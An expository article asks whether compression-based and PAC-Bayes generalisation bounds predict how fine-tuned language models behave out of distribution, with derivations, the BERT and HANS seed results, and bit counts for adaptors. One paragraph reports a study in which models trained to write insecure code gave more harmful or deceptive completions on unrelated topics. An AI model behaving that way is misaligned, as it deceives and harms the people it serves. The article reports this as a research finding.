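# Do compression-based generalisation bounds predict how fine-tuned language models behave outside their training distribution?

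## What would it mean to predict a fine-tuned model's behaviour from its simplicity?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how often a trained model will err on new data, given its error rate on the training data and its complexity. Compression-based bounds measure complexity by the number of bits needed to describe the model fully enough to rebuild it, and a shorter description gives a lower limit. Researchers now compute such bounds for language models, including fine-tuned ones, which are base models trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In their standard form, the bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data. But users will also give a fine-tuned model longer documents, odd phrasings and tasks that the fine-tuning data never contained. The theorems do not imply that a simpler model will cope better with these. Many people expect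 that it will, and they may be right, but for the most part only experiments can settle it.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) illustrate the difficulty of such predictions in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model, 100 times on a dataset called MNLI. Every copy started from the same base weights and made three passes over the same examples. Only the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples varied with the random seed. On MNLI examples not used in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On one category of a second test, HANS, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

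### MNLI and HANS

Both datasets pose the same task, natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI. Crowdworkers read a sentence taken from speech or writing and wrote three new ones: one that must be true, one that might be true, and one that must be false. MNLI's training set has 392,702 pairs.

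The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can correctly answer "entailment" by working out who paid whom, or by checking only whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. If the judge and the actor swap places in the premise, the word-matching rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong. Such a rule is called a shortcut, meaning that it fits the training data about as well as the intended rule but fails on other inputs.

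HANS consists of sentence pairs that separate the two rules. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) generated 30,000 of them from templates to test for the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Linguists who had not seen the test before got 97% right and crowdworkers got 76%, and the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves.

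The 100 BERT copies did not. Where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. Where it gives the wrong answer, the result depended on the seed:

| Construction | Example of a pair that is not an entailment | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer / The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
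| Prepositional phrase | The tourist behind the judge saw the actors / The actors saw the judge | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The lawyer thanked the author who the judge knew / The author thanked the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctor saw the lawyer and the actor / The lawyer saw the actor | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was helped by the judge / The student helped the judge | 0% | 4% | 1% |

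Each row is based on 1,000 pairs, so sampling noise in the test explains at most a point or two of the difference between copies. The copies diverged more on some kinds of pairs than on others. All of them failed on passives, and none averaged above 24% on the pairs that target the two narrower shortcuts. The seed mattered where BERT was close to learning the right rule. In the original HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues had tested a single BERT run, which scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects. Some of the later 100 copies did learn to tell a subject from an object, though the single run would have suggested that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot.

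MNLI scores cannot show any of this, because the relevant examples are too rare. Only 2,158 training pairs support the overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it. Those 261 are less than 0.07% of the training set, so a copy that gets all such pairs wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a second crude rule can handle these without any grasp of syntax.

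BERT is an old and small model, and stronger ones do better on HANS. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared BERT with its successor, RoBERTa, after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, using three seeds. BERT scored about 52% on HANS overall, where chance is 50%, and RoBERTa scored about 74%. But MNLI and HANS scores are still only loosely connected in larger models. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further trained copies of Llama-2-7B that had already learned MNLI well. Llama-2-7B is about sixty times the size of BERT. The MNLI score hardly changed, while the HANS score rose or fell depending on the training data.

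### Risk, training error and the gap

Write $h$ for a model, $D$ for the distribution that produces examples $(x, y)$, and $S$ for a training sample of $n$ examples. The sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if each example comes separately from the one fixed distribution $D$. The risk of $h$ is its expected loss over $D$, and its training error is the average loss on $S$:

$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(h(x),y)], \qquad \hat R_S(h) = \frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y).$$

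If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of wrong answers. The generalisation gap is $R_D(h) - \hat R_S(h)$. We can't observe the risk directly, but we can estimate it by testing on fresh examples. Each BERT copy labels 84% of unseen MNLI pairs correctly, so its estimated risk is about 16%.

In-distribution data come from $D$, the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution data come from some other distribution $D'$. A fine-tuned model has a single training error, but its risk depends on the test distribution, and the standard bounds concern only $R_D(h)$. The BERT copies, for example, have nearly equal risks on MNLI but very different risks on parts of HANS.

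The copies came from full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. A method that needs fewer resources freezes the base model and trains an adaptor, a small set of added numbers. The usual kind today is LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. A computer can store a low-rank matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Adaptors matter here because they leave far fewer numbers to describe.

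### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers very different situations. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies them by factoring the data distribution as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $p(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of labels for a given input. In covariate shift only $p(x)$ changes, in label shift only $p(y\mid x)$ changes, and in full shift both change.

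The mildest shift is to new inputs under the same rule. In MNLI, for example, five of the ten genres occur only in the test data. The best of the early models that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones, so a shift can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Longer inputs are harder. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) had earlier found that some runs added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but that results varied widely between seeds.

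HANS breaks a correlation in MNLI between the label and one feature of the input. Hupkes and colleagues classify this as covariate shift because the meaning of entailment stays the same. When all the words of a hypothesis occur in the premise, the label is entailment 89% of the time in MNLI (2,158 of 2,419 pairs) and 50% of the time in HANS. A model that has learned this feature instead of the rule for entailment will fail on HANS, and its training error doesn't show which it has learned. Zhao and colleagues produced a purer version with models that turn English statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order. Across 80 seeds, most of the six-layer models applied the correct rule to every test sentence, while some applied the word-order rule to every one.

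A new kind of task is furthest from the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) used LoRA to train 12 open models to write insecure code, then had them complete sentences on unrelated subjects such as betrayal and power. They checked whether these models gave more harmful or deceptive completions than the same models trained on secure code. Two models did so on both seeds tried, and three more, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did so on only one. The effect can therefore depend on the seed even in a large model, although two seeds per model are too few to say how strongly. It is unclear what the "right" generalisation from the training data to these sentences would be, and an error rate on code, however low, does not limit what the model writes about betrayal.

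### Bits and codes

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and $k$ bits can single out one of $2^k$ possibilities. Seven bits are enough to pick one BERT copy from a numbered list of 100, since $2^7 = 128$. A code is an agreement about which string of bits stands for which object. If no string is the beginning of another, so that a receiver knows where each one ends, the lengths $L(h)$ of the strings must satisfy Kraft's inequality,

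$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

At most $2^k$ objects can therefore have a string of $k$ bits or fewer, so short strings are scarce. Choosing a code is much like assigning a probability to each object. An object assigned probability $p$ gets a string of about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more probable objects get shorter strings.

For a generalisation bound, the code must be fixed before anyone sees the training sample. A receiver who already holds the MNLI training data, the base model and the training program can rebuild any of the 100 copies from its seed, which takes seven bits. But that code depends on the training data, so the bound cannot use it. Without the data, the receiver needs the weights themselves. BERT has about 110 million weights, which take 3.5 billion bits at 32 bits each. The labels of the whole MNLI training set, with three options each, take only about 620,000 bits. A description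 thousands of times longer than the labels is no evidence that the model has found a pattern in them. The solution is to treat the base model as known to both sender and receiver, and to count only the bits that describe what fine-tuning changed.

Three families of measure put a number on simplicity:

- **Description length** is the number of bits needed to specify a model, or data, under a code fixed in advance.
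- **PAC-Bayes divergence** replaces the single model with a distribution over models. It compares the prior, a distribution fixed before seeing the sample, with the posterior, which is chosen afterwards; the divergence is the average number of extra bits it takes to encode models from the posterior with the code that suits the prior.
- **Weight norms and flatness** describe the geometry of the trained network. A norm measures how large the weights are or how far they moved from their starting values, and flatness means that the loss rises little when someone slightly perturbs them.

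### Guarantees and predictors

People discussing simplicity and generalisation often conflate the claims that a bound holds, that it is tight, and that a measure ranks models correctly.

A bound $B$ holds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample $S$, the error satisfies $R_D(h) \le B(h,S)$ for every model $h$ that training might return. The user chooses $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure, say 5%. Showing that a bound holds requires a proof, but a bound can hold without being informative, since every classifier has an error of at most 100%. A bound no better than that is called vacuous.

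A bound is tight if it is close to the true risk. Judging tightness requires computing the bound for an actual model and comparing it with that model's error on fresh data. The BERT copies have a risk near 16%, so bounds of 20% and 90% could both hold, but only the 20% bound would be tight.

A measure ranks two models correctly if the one with the lower value generalises better. Only the order of the values matters, so multiplying them all by a thousand changes nothing. The usual score, Kendall's coefficient, is the number of pairs of models that the measure orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 (every pair wrong) to +1 (every pair right).

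None of these properties implies the others. A bound of 20% for each of the 100 copies would hold and be tight, yet it would not distinguish one copy from another. A norm could rank the copies perfectly even if the bound built on it were 4,000%. Measures also have a mixed record on ranking. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and reported surprising failures alongside some promising candidates. In *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021), PAC-Bayes flatness measures correlated best with generalisation, but many measures failed outright in at least one comparison between groups of networks. An average correlation can hide such failures.

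Different kinds of evidence support different claims. A proof shows that a bound holds for the distribution named in its assumptions. Computing the bound shows whether it is tight for particular models. A correlation across many trained models shows that a measure ranks similar models on the test distribution used. If that test data was in-distribution, the correlation does not show that the measure also ranks them on an out-of-distribution test set such as HANS. A quantity that explains one bad run after the fact supports a claim about ranking only if it also identifies the bad runs in new experiments.

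In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) trained adaptors on MNLI in the hope that fewer trainable parameters would push the model towards more general rules. With RoBERTa-large, the adaptor matched full fine-tuning on MNLI (90.4% against 90.3%) but did worse on HANS (75.9% against 80.0%). Adaptors also did worse on HANS with the three other base models they tried. This counts against a crude link between training fewer parameters and better behaviour under shift. But the random seed complicates all such comparisons, and each adaptor result comes from a single run. Switching to another training program also raised fully fine-tuned BERT from 54% to 69% on HANS, a bigger change than most of the gaps between adaptors and full fine-tuning.

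The 100 BERT copies share the same architecture, data and training program. To predict behaviour on HANS, a measure would have to distinguish the copy that gets 66% of the swapped pairs right from a copy that gets none, without using any HANS sentences. The number of weights cannot do this, since it is the same for every copy. Flatness might, and researchers have tested it on these models.

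## How does a short description turn into an error guarantee?

Compression bounds rest on a counting argument. A model can do well on a training sample by luck, but only a few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of those few does well by luck alone. The proof needs an inequality about averages and a way to divide a small probability among many models.

### A model chosen before the sample

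Suppose someone picks a model $h$ first and draws the sample $S$ of $n$ examples afterwards. The training error then scatters around the risk, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from the following form of it, which holds for any $t>0$ when the loss lies between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{tn(R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\right] \le e^{nt^2/8}.$$

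By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a value $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Applying this to the exponential gives

$$\Pr\left[R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h) > s\right] \le e^{nt^2/8 - tns}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=4s$, and so

$$\Pr\left[R_D(h) > \hat R_S(h) + s\right] \le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the accepted chance of failure, gives $s=\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. With 792 examples and $\delta=0.05$, $s$ is 0.043. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary held-out test set. If a finished model gets 10% of 792 fresh examples wrong, then with 95% confidence its risk is at most about 14%.

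The argument so far makes two assumptions. The first is that the training examples are independent. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the argument needs independence to replace the mean of that product with the product of the means. The second is that the test data come from the training distribution. The training error scatters around $R_D(h)$ because the training examples come from the same $D$ that defines the risk. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) allows independent training examples to come from different distributions, but the risk in its theorems is then the average error over those same distributions, so it still concerns the sources of the training data.

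### A model chosen after the sample

Training picks a model because it does well on the sample, so we cannot treat that model as if it had been chosen beforehand. If $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, each give random yes-or-no answers, every rule has a risk of 50%, but on a sample of 20 examples we should expect one of them to get all 20 right. A learner that returns this rule has a training error of zero, but the rule's risk is still 50%.

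The remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $M$ candidate models, the chance that any of them has a risk more than $s$ above its training error is at most $Me^{-2ns^2}$, so a gap of

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

covers all of them at once. In Alquier's example, the best of 100 classifiers gets 26% of 1,000 examples wrong. With 95% confidence its risk is below 32.2%, whereas a single classifier chosen in advance would have a limit of 29.9%. The search over 100 candidates costs only 2.3 percentage points because $M$ enters through its logarithm.

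This version gives every candidate the same share $\delta/M$ of the failure probability, which is wasteful for a very large set of models and impossible for an infinite one. The shares can instead be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than $\delta$. Code lengths supply such shares. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as a string of bits, the string begins with the $L(h)$-bit codeword of $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the string can begin with at most one model's codeword, and the probabilities sum to at most 1. This proves Kraft's inequality, which implies that at most $2^k$ models can have codewords of $k$ bits or fewer.

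Now give each model the share $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$ and choose its gap $s_h$ to match:

$$e^{-2ns_h^2}=\delta\,2^{-L(h)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_h=\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The total chance of failure is at most $\sum_h \delta\,2^{-L(h)}\le\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every model in the code satisfies

$$R_D(h)\le \hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

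McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, calls this kind of result an Occam bound, after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. The factor $\ln 2$ only converts bits to natural logarithms. Halving the gap requires about four times as many examples or a quarter of the bits.

The third assumption applies to the shares. They must not depend on the sample, so the code must not either. Otherwise one could train a model first and then write a code that describes it in one bit, and the bound would be worthless.

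The theorem puts no such restriction on training. It covers all models at once, so a training program may search among them in any way, and the same examples can be used both to train the model and to compute the bound. The size of the set searched doesn't matter in itself either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a set with a million times as many models needs only about 20 more bits to name each one.

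### A model with no training errors

If the model makes no mistakes on the sample, there is a sharper form with a shorter proof. A model with risk $p$ labels one random example correctly with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-p)^n$. Set this equal to the model's share of the failure probability, $\delta\,2^{-L(h)}$, and solve for $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model with zero training error then satisfies

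$$R_D(h)\le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\le \frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits per training example, plus a small term for confidence. It has no square root, so ten times the data cuts it to about a tenth, whereas the general form would shrink only by a factor of about three. For the lucky rule among the million random ones, which takes 20 bits to name and fits 20 examples, the bound is 84%, well above the true risk of 50%.

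McAllester explains why a union bound of this kind can't do much better. A model that makes no errors on the sample may still fail on some rare type of input that the sample does not contain. If such inputs make up less than about $(L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$ of the distribution, the sample is too likely to miss them by chance for the bound to rule out this failure in a model of that length.

### From code length to PAC-Bayes

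The Occam bound covers one model at a time and needs a list of models, each with a codeword. PAC-Bayes bounds extend it to a distribution over models, which may be continuous. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the sample, the risk is close to the value the bound gives.

Write $P$ for the prior, which must not depend on the sample, and $Q$ for the posterior, which may. Let $R_D(Q)$ and $\hat R_S(Q)$ be the average risk and average training error of models drawn from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$:

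$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

The simplest PAC-Bayes theorem, which Alquier takes from an earlier work by Catoni, has a parameter $\lambda>0$ that the user must fix in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

$$R_D(Q)\le \hat R_S(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The proof begins with Hoeffding's inequality as before, with $\lambda$ in place of $tn$. For each fixed model, the mean of $e^{\lambda(R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h))}$ over samples is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. Averaging over models drawn from $P$ preserves this limit, and because $P$ does not depend on the sample, we may swap the order of the two averages:

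$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{\lambda(R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h))}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}.$$

By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the inner average is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$. This is still a statement about models drawn from the prior. To move to the posterior, the proof uses a general inequality, valid for any function $f$ of the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[f(h)]\le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{f(h)}\right].$$

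The theorem follows from setting $f(h)=\lambda(R_D(h)-\hat R_S(h))$, substituting the bound on the inner average, and dividing by $\lambda$. The divergence term accounts for the move from a distribution chosen independently of the sample to one chosen using it, and it replaces the union bound used for a list of models.

Now concentrate the posterior on a single model $h$ and set the prior to $P(h)=2^{-L(h)}$. The divergence becomes

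$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}=L(h)\ln 2.$$

If the values $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to less than 1, rescaling them to sum to 1 raises every probability, which can only lower the divergence. The remaining terms are smallest at $\lambda=\sqrt{8n(L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))}$. For a list of models, $\lambda$ can differ between models in the proof, and this value depends only on the code length, which is known in advance. Substituting it gives exactly the Occam bound.

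A posterior spread over many models can need fewer bits than a single model. Suppose 1,024 models with 91-bit codewords all fit the sample equally well. Naming one of them takes 91 bits, but choosing one at random takes only 81, because their combined prior probability is $2^{10}\cdot 2^{-91} = 2^{-81}$. The bound therefore doesn't count final digits of the weights that make no difference to the fit. However, the guarantee covers the average risk of the random choice, not the risk of a particular model. When the prior and posterior are Gaussian distributions over the weights, the divergence between them grows with the squared distance between their centres, which is why weight norms appear in such bounds.

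Despite its name, the prior doesn't have to be an accurate belief about which models are likely to be right for the theorem to apply. If the prior is poorly chosen, the bound still holds but is loose.

### Tighter forms for low error

If a model errs with probability $p$, the variance of its 0-or-1 loss is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but 0.0475 at $p=0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes a variance of 0.25 at every error rate, so its bound is looser than necessary when the error rate is low. Two better-known PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by accounting for the smaller variance.

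The Seeger–Langford form uses the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability $q$ and one with probability $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every posterior $Q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R_S(Q)\,\|\,R_D(Q)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The bound on the risk is the largest value of $R_D(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality, which is easy to compute. Call the right-hand side $c$. When $p$ and $q$ are close, $\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about $(p-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$, so the gap between them is at most about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,c}$. Replacing $p(1-p)$ with its maximum of 1/4 gives the familiar but looser $\sqrt{c/2}$. At a risk of 5%, the first estimate of the gap is less than half the second.

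Catoni's form writes the bound out directly. For a fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$,

$$R_D(Q)\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda\hat R_S(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

It is tighter for the same reason: the proof uses the exact exponential average of a 0-or-1 loss, where Hoeffding's inequality uses a worst-case approximation. If the training error is zero, $\lambda$ drops out of the numerator. As $\lambda$ then grows without limit, the denominator approaches 1, and the result is the zero-error bound from above with the divergence in place of $L(h)\ln 2$. In Catoni's numerical example, which has a single fixed model, 1,000 examples, a training error of 20% and $\delta=0.01$, the sharper method limits the risk to 24.0% and Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 24.8%. The advantage is small because the training error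 is not very low.

The best $\lambda$ depends on the training error, which nobody knows in advance. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a version that holds for all $\lambda$ at once and replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with the slightly larger $\ln((2+\sqrt{2n})/\delta)$. For 792 examples, this loosens the bound as much as lengthening the description by about five bits. They also show that minimising this version over $\lambda$ gives the same bound as solving the Seeger–Langford inequality.

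### Three worked cases

The adaptors that Lamb and colleagues trained to label text as safe or unsafe provide realistic sizes. One of the smallest, made for a model with eight billion weights, takes 80 bits to store. An 80-bit string on its own is not yet a codeword, since a receiver who also expects strings of other lengths would not know where it ends. The sender must therefore state the length first, in a code that marks its own end. Lamb and colleagues use the Elias delta code, which takes

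$$\lfloor\log_2 L\rfloor+2\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 L\rfloor+1)\rfloor+1$$

bits for a string of length $L$, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For $L=80$ this is $6+4+1=11$ bits, which makes 91 in total. With 792 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the Occam gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{91\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\cdot 792}}=\sqrt{\frac{63.1+3.0}{1584}}\approx 0.20.$$

A 576-bit adaptor needs a 16-bit prefix, which makes its description 592 bits long, and with the same 792 examples the gap is about 0.51. An ordinary LoRA adaptor is far larger, even after heavy compression. One of 800,000 bits needs a prefix of only 28 bits, but the gap is about 0.96 even with 300,567 examples.

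The table adds the sharper bound, which for a single coded model is the largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\,\|\,p)\le (L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. The extra term with $\sqrt{2n}$ is unnecessary here because the weighted union bound also works with Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's. The training errors of 0% and 10% are illustrative.

| Adaptor | Examples | Bits per example | Occam bound, 0% training error | Sharper bound, 0% training error | Occam bound, 10% training error | Sharper bound, 10% training error |
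|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 792 | 0.11 | 20% | 8% | 30% | 26% |
| 576 bits | 792 | 0.75 | 51% | 41% | 61% | 59% |
| 800,000 bits | 300,567 | 2.66 | 96% | 84% | 106% | 91% |

Tossing a coin gives a risk of 50% on a safe-or-unsafe decision, so the first adaptor has a meaningful guarantee and the third does not. The second adaptor's guarantee is better than a coin toss only with the sharper bound and a training error close to zero. These differences come mostly from the number of bits per example. The largest adaptor's 800,000 bits could store all 300,567 labels more than twice over, so its length does not rule out memorisation. Reducing its gap to 0.20 would take about 6.9 million examples.

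### Why the base model costs no bits

The 80 bits describe only the change to the base model, which may have billions of weights. We can leave those weights out of the count because the proof requires only codewords that satisfy Kraft's inequality and a fixed rule for turning each codeword into a model. The rule can be arbitrarily complex. Here, it decompresses the string, reads off the adaptor's numbers and adds the adaptor to the base model. Each codeword still produces exactly one model, so at most $2^{91}$ models have codewords of 91 bits or fewer, whatever the size of the base model.

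The guarantee requires that the rule, including the base model, not depend on the sample $S$. Fixing the base model before drawing the sample ensures this. Lamb and colleagues stress that the base model may still depend on the distribution $D$. Its developers may have trained it on similar text, or even on the same task, as long as they did not use the examples in $S$. Eighty bits of adaptation are enough because the base model already does most of the task.

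Any choice that uses the sample adds bits to the description. Picking the best of $K$ settings adds $\log_2 K$ bits, rounded up, to record which one it was. A prompt selected for its score on the sample has to be part of the description, but one written beforehand adds no bits.

In PAC-Bayes terms, the base model shapes the prior. *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes pre-training as moving prior probability away from weights that cannot represent language, so that the posterior after fine-tuning lies closer to the prior and the bound is tighter. As evidence, the paper reports that on MNLI, 1% of the weights in one part of the language model RoBERTa-large accounted for 99% of the size of the gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights). This suggests that a small change is enough to adapt the model,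 but it does not measure the divergence between the posterior and the prior.

### Why a large bound is not evidence of a large error

The theorem gives only an upper limit on risk. A short description together with a low training error implies a low risk on $D$, with high probability, but a long description doesn't imply that the risk is high or low.

The difference can be very wide, as it is for the 100 BERT copies. At 3.5 billion bits for each copy's weights, the Occam gap on MNLI is about 56, or 5,600%, while the actual risk is about 16%. The bound is vacuous, so reading it as a warning would be a mistake.

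A measured length may also overstate how complex a model is. The Occam bound would be tightest with the shortest possible description, but no general procedure can find it. Researchers instead use the shortest description their compression program produces, which is always valid but may be far from the shortest possible. If a better code, also fixed in advance, reduced an 800,000-bit adaptor to 80 bits, the guarantee would improve, but the adaptor's predictions and risk would stay exactly the same.

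## How many bits does fine-tuning add to a model?

No general procedure finds the shortest description of a model, so researchers count bits in other ways. They can compress the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, add up the bits needed to send the training labels to someone who trains an identical model on them, or estimate how precise the weights need to be for the model to keep working. These methods can give very different answers for the same model.

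### Coding the change in the weights

Subtracting a weight matrix of the base model from its fine-tuned version leaves the weight change, $\Delta$. At the usual 16 bits per entry, the change takes up as much space as the model itself. Quantisation shortens it by rounding every entry to one of a few allowed values. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the sign of each entry and one stored scale per matrix, the average absolute value of its $N$ entries:

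$$\hat\Delta_{ij}=\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{ij}),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{ij}|\Delta_{ij}|.$$

This $\alpha$ minimises the total squared rounding error. For example, changes of 0.003, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.002 become 0.002, −0.002, 0.002 and −0.002. The signs for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns take 16.8 million bits, and the scale adds almost nothing.

After a brief adjustment of the scales, the compressed models worked nearly as well as the originals. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-2-7B scored 13.6%, its chat version 22.7%, and the compressed chat version 20.2%. A low-rank approximation of the fine-tuning change, which takes roughly as many bits, scored only 11.8%. The number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning adds therefore depends heavily on how the change is encoded.

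One bit per weight is not always enough. *Delta-CoMe* (2024) reported that it worked for chat models but clearly damaged models fine-tuned for maths and code. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) linked such failures to the amount of fine-tuning data. When the data for an eight-billion-weight Llama model increased from 100,000 examples to 14 million, the average size of the weight change more than quadrupled. Across five heavily fine-tuned models, one bit per weight reduced performance by 56% on average. Two bits per weight, with half of them used for a low-rank correction of the rounding error, preserved about 94% of performance.

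Lossless coding can store the rounded values in fewer bits if some are more common than others. If 90% of the entries round to zero, 5% to a positive value and 5% to a negative one, a good code needs about 0.57 bits per entry, compared with 1.58 if all three values were equally common. Lossless coding doesn't shorten a list of signs in this way when plus and minus are about equally common.

If we use such a code in a generalisation bound, we must measure the training error on the decoded model, because rounding can change the model's predictions. Coarser rounding saves bits but may raise the training error. Even at one bit per weight, a model with seven billion weights would need nearly ten billion training examples to reduce the Occam gap to 0.5.

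### Why the number of parameters is a poor measure

Much shorter descriptions are possible if training can move the weights in only a few directions. Researchers call the smallest number of directions needed for a task its intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) found that training 200 parameters was enough for RoBERTa, which has 335 million weights, to reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on one task (cited in Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*). *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reported similar results for large language models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully fine-tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

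Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adaptor for an eight-billion-weight Llama model has about three million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, first extracts the dominant directions of each weight matrix $W$, which give the factors $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$. It then changes the matrix to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_iP_i\right)V^\top.$$

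The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training sets only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share, so a few numbers can change weights throughout the model. A receiver with the base model can recompute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ and regenerate the $P_i$ from an agreed seed. Thirteen $v_i$ at 16 bits each therefore describe the fine-tuning in 208 bits.

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion weights, by training only 13 numbers, and it scored 91% on GSM8K. It is unclear how much of this score came from fine-tuning, since the original model scored 76% in one of their experiments and 88.2% in another. Their results on harder tests are more informative. Training 13 numbers raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which raised it to 55.2%.

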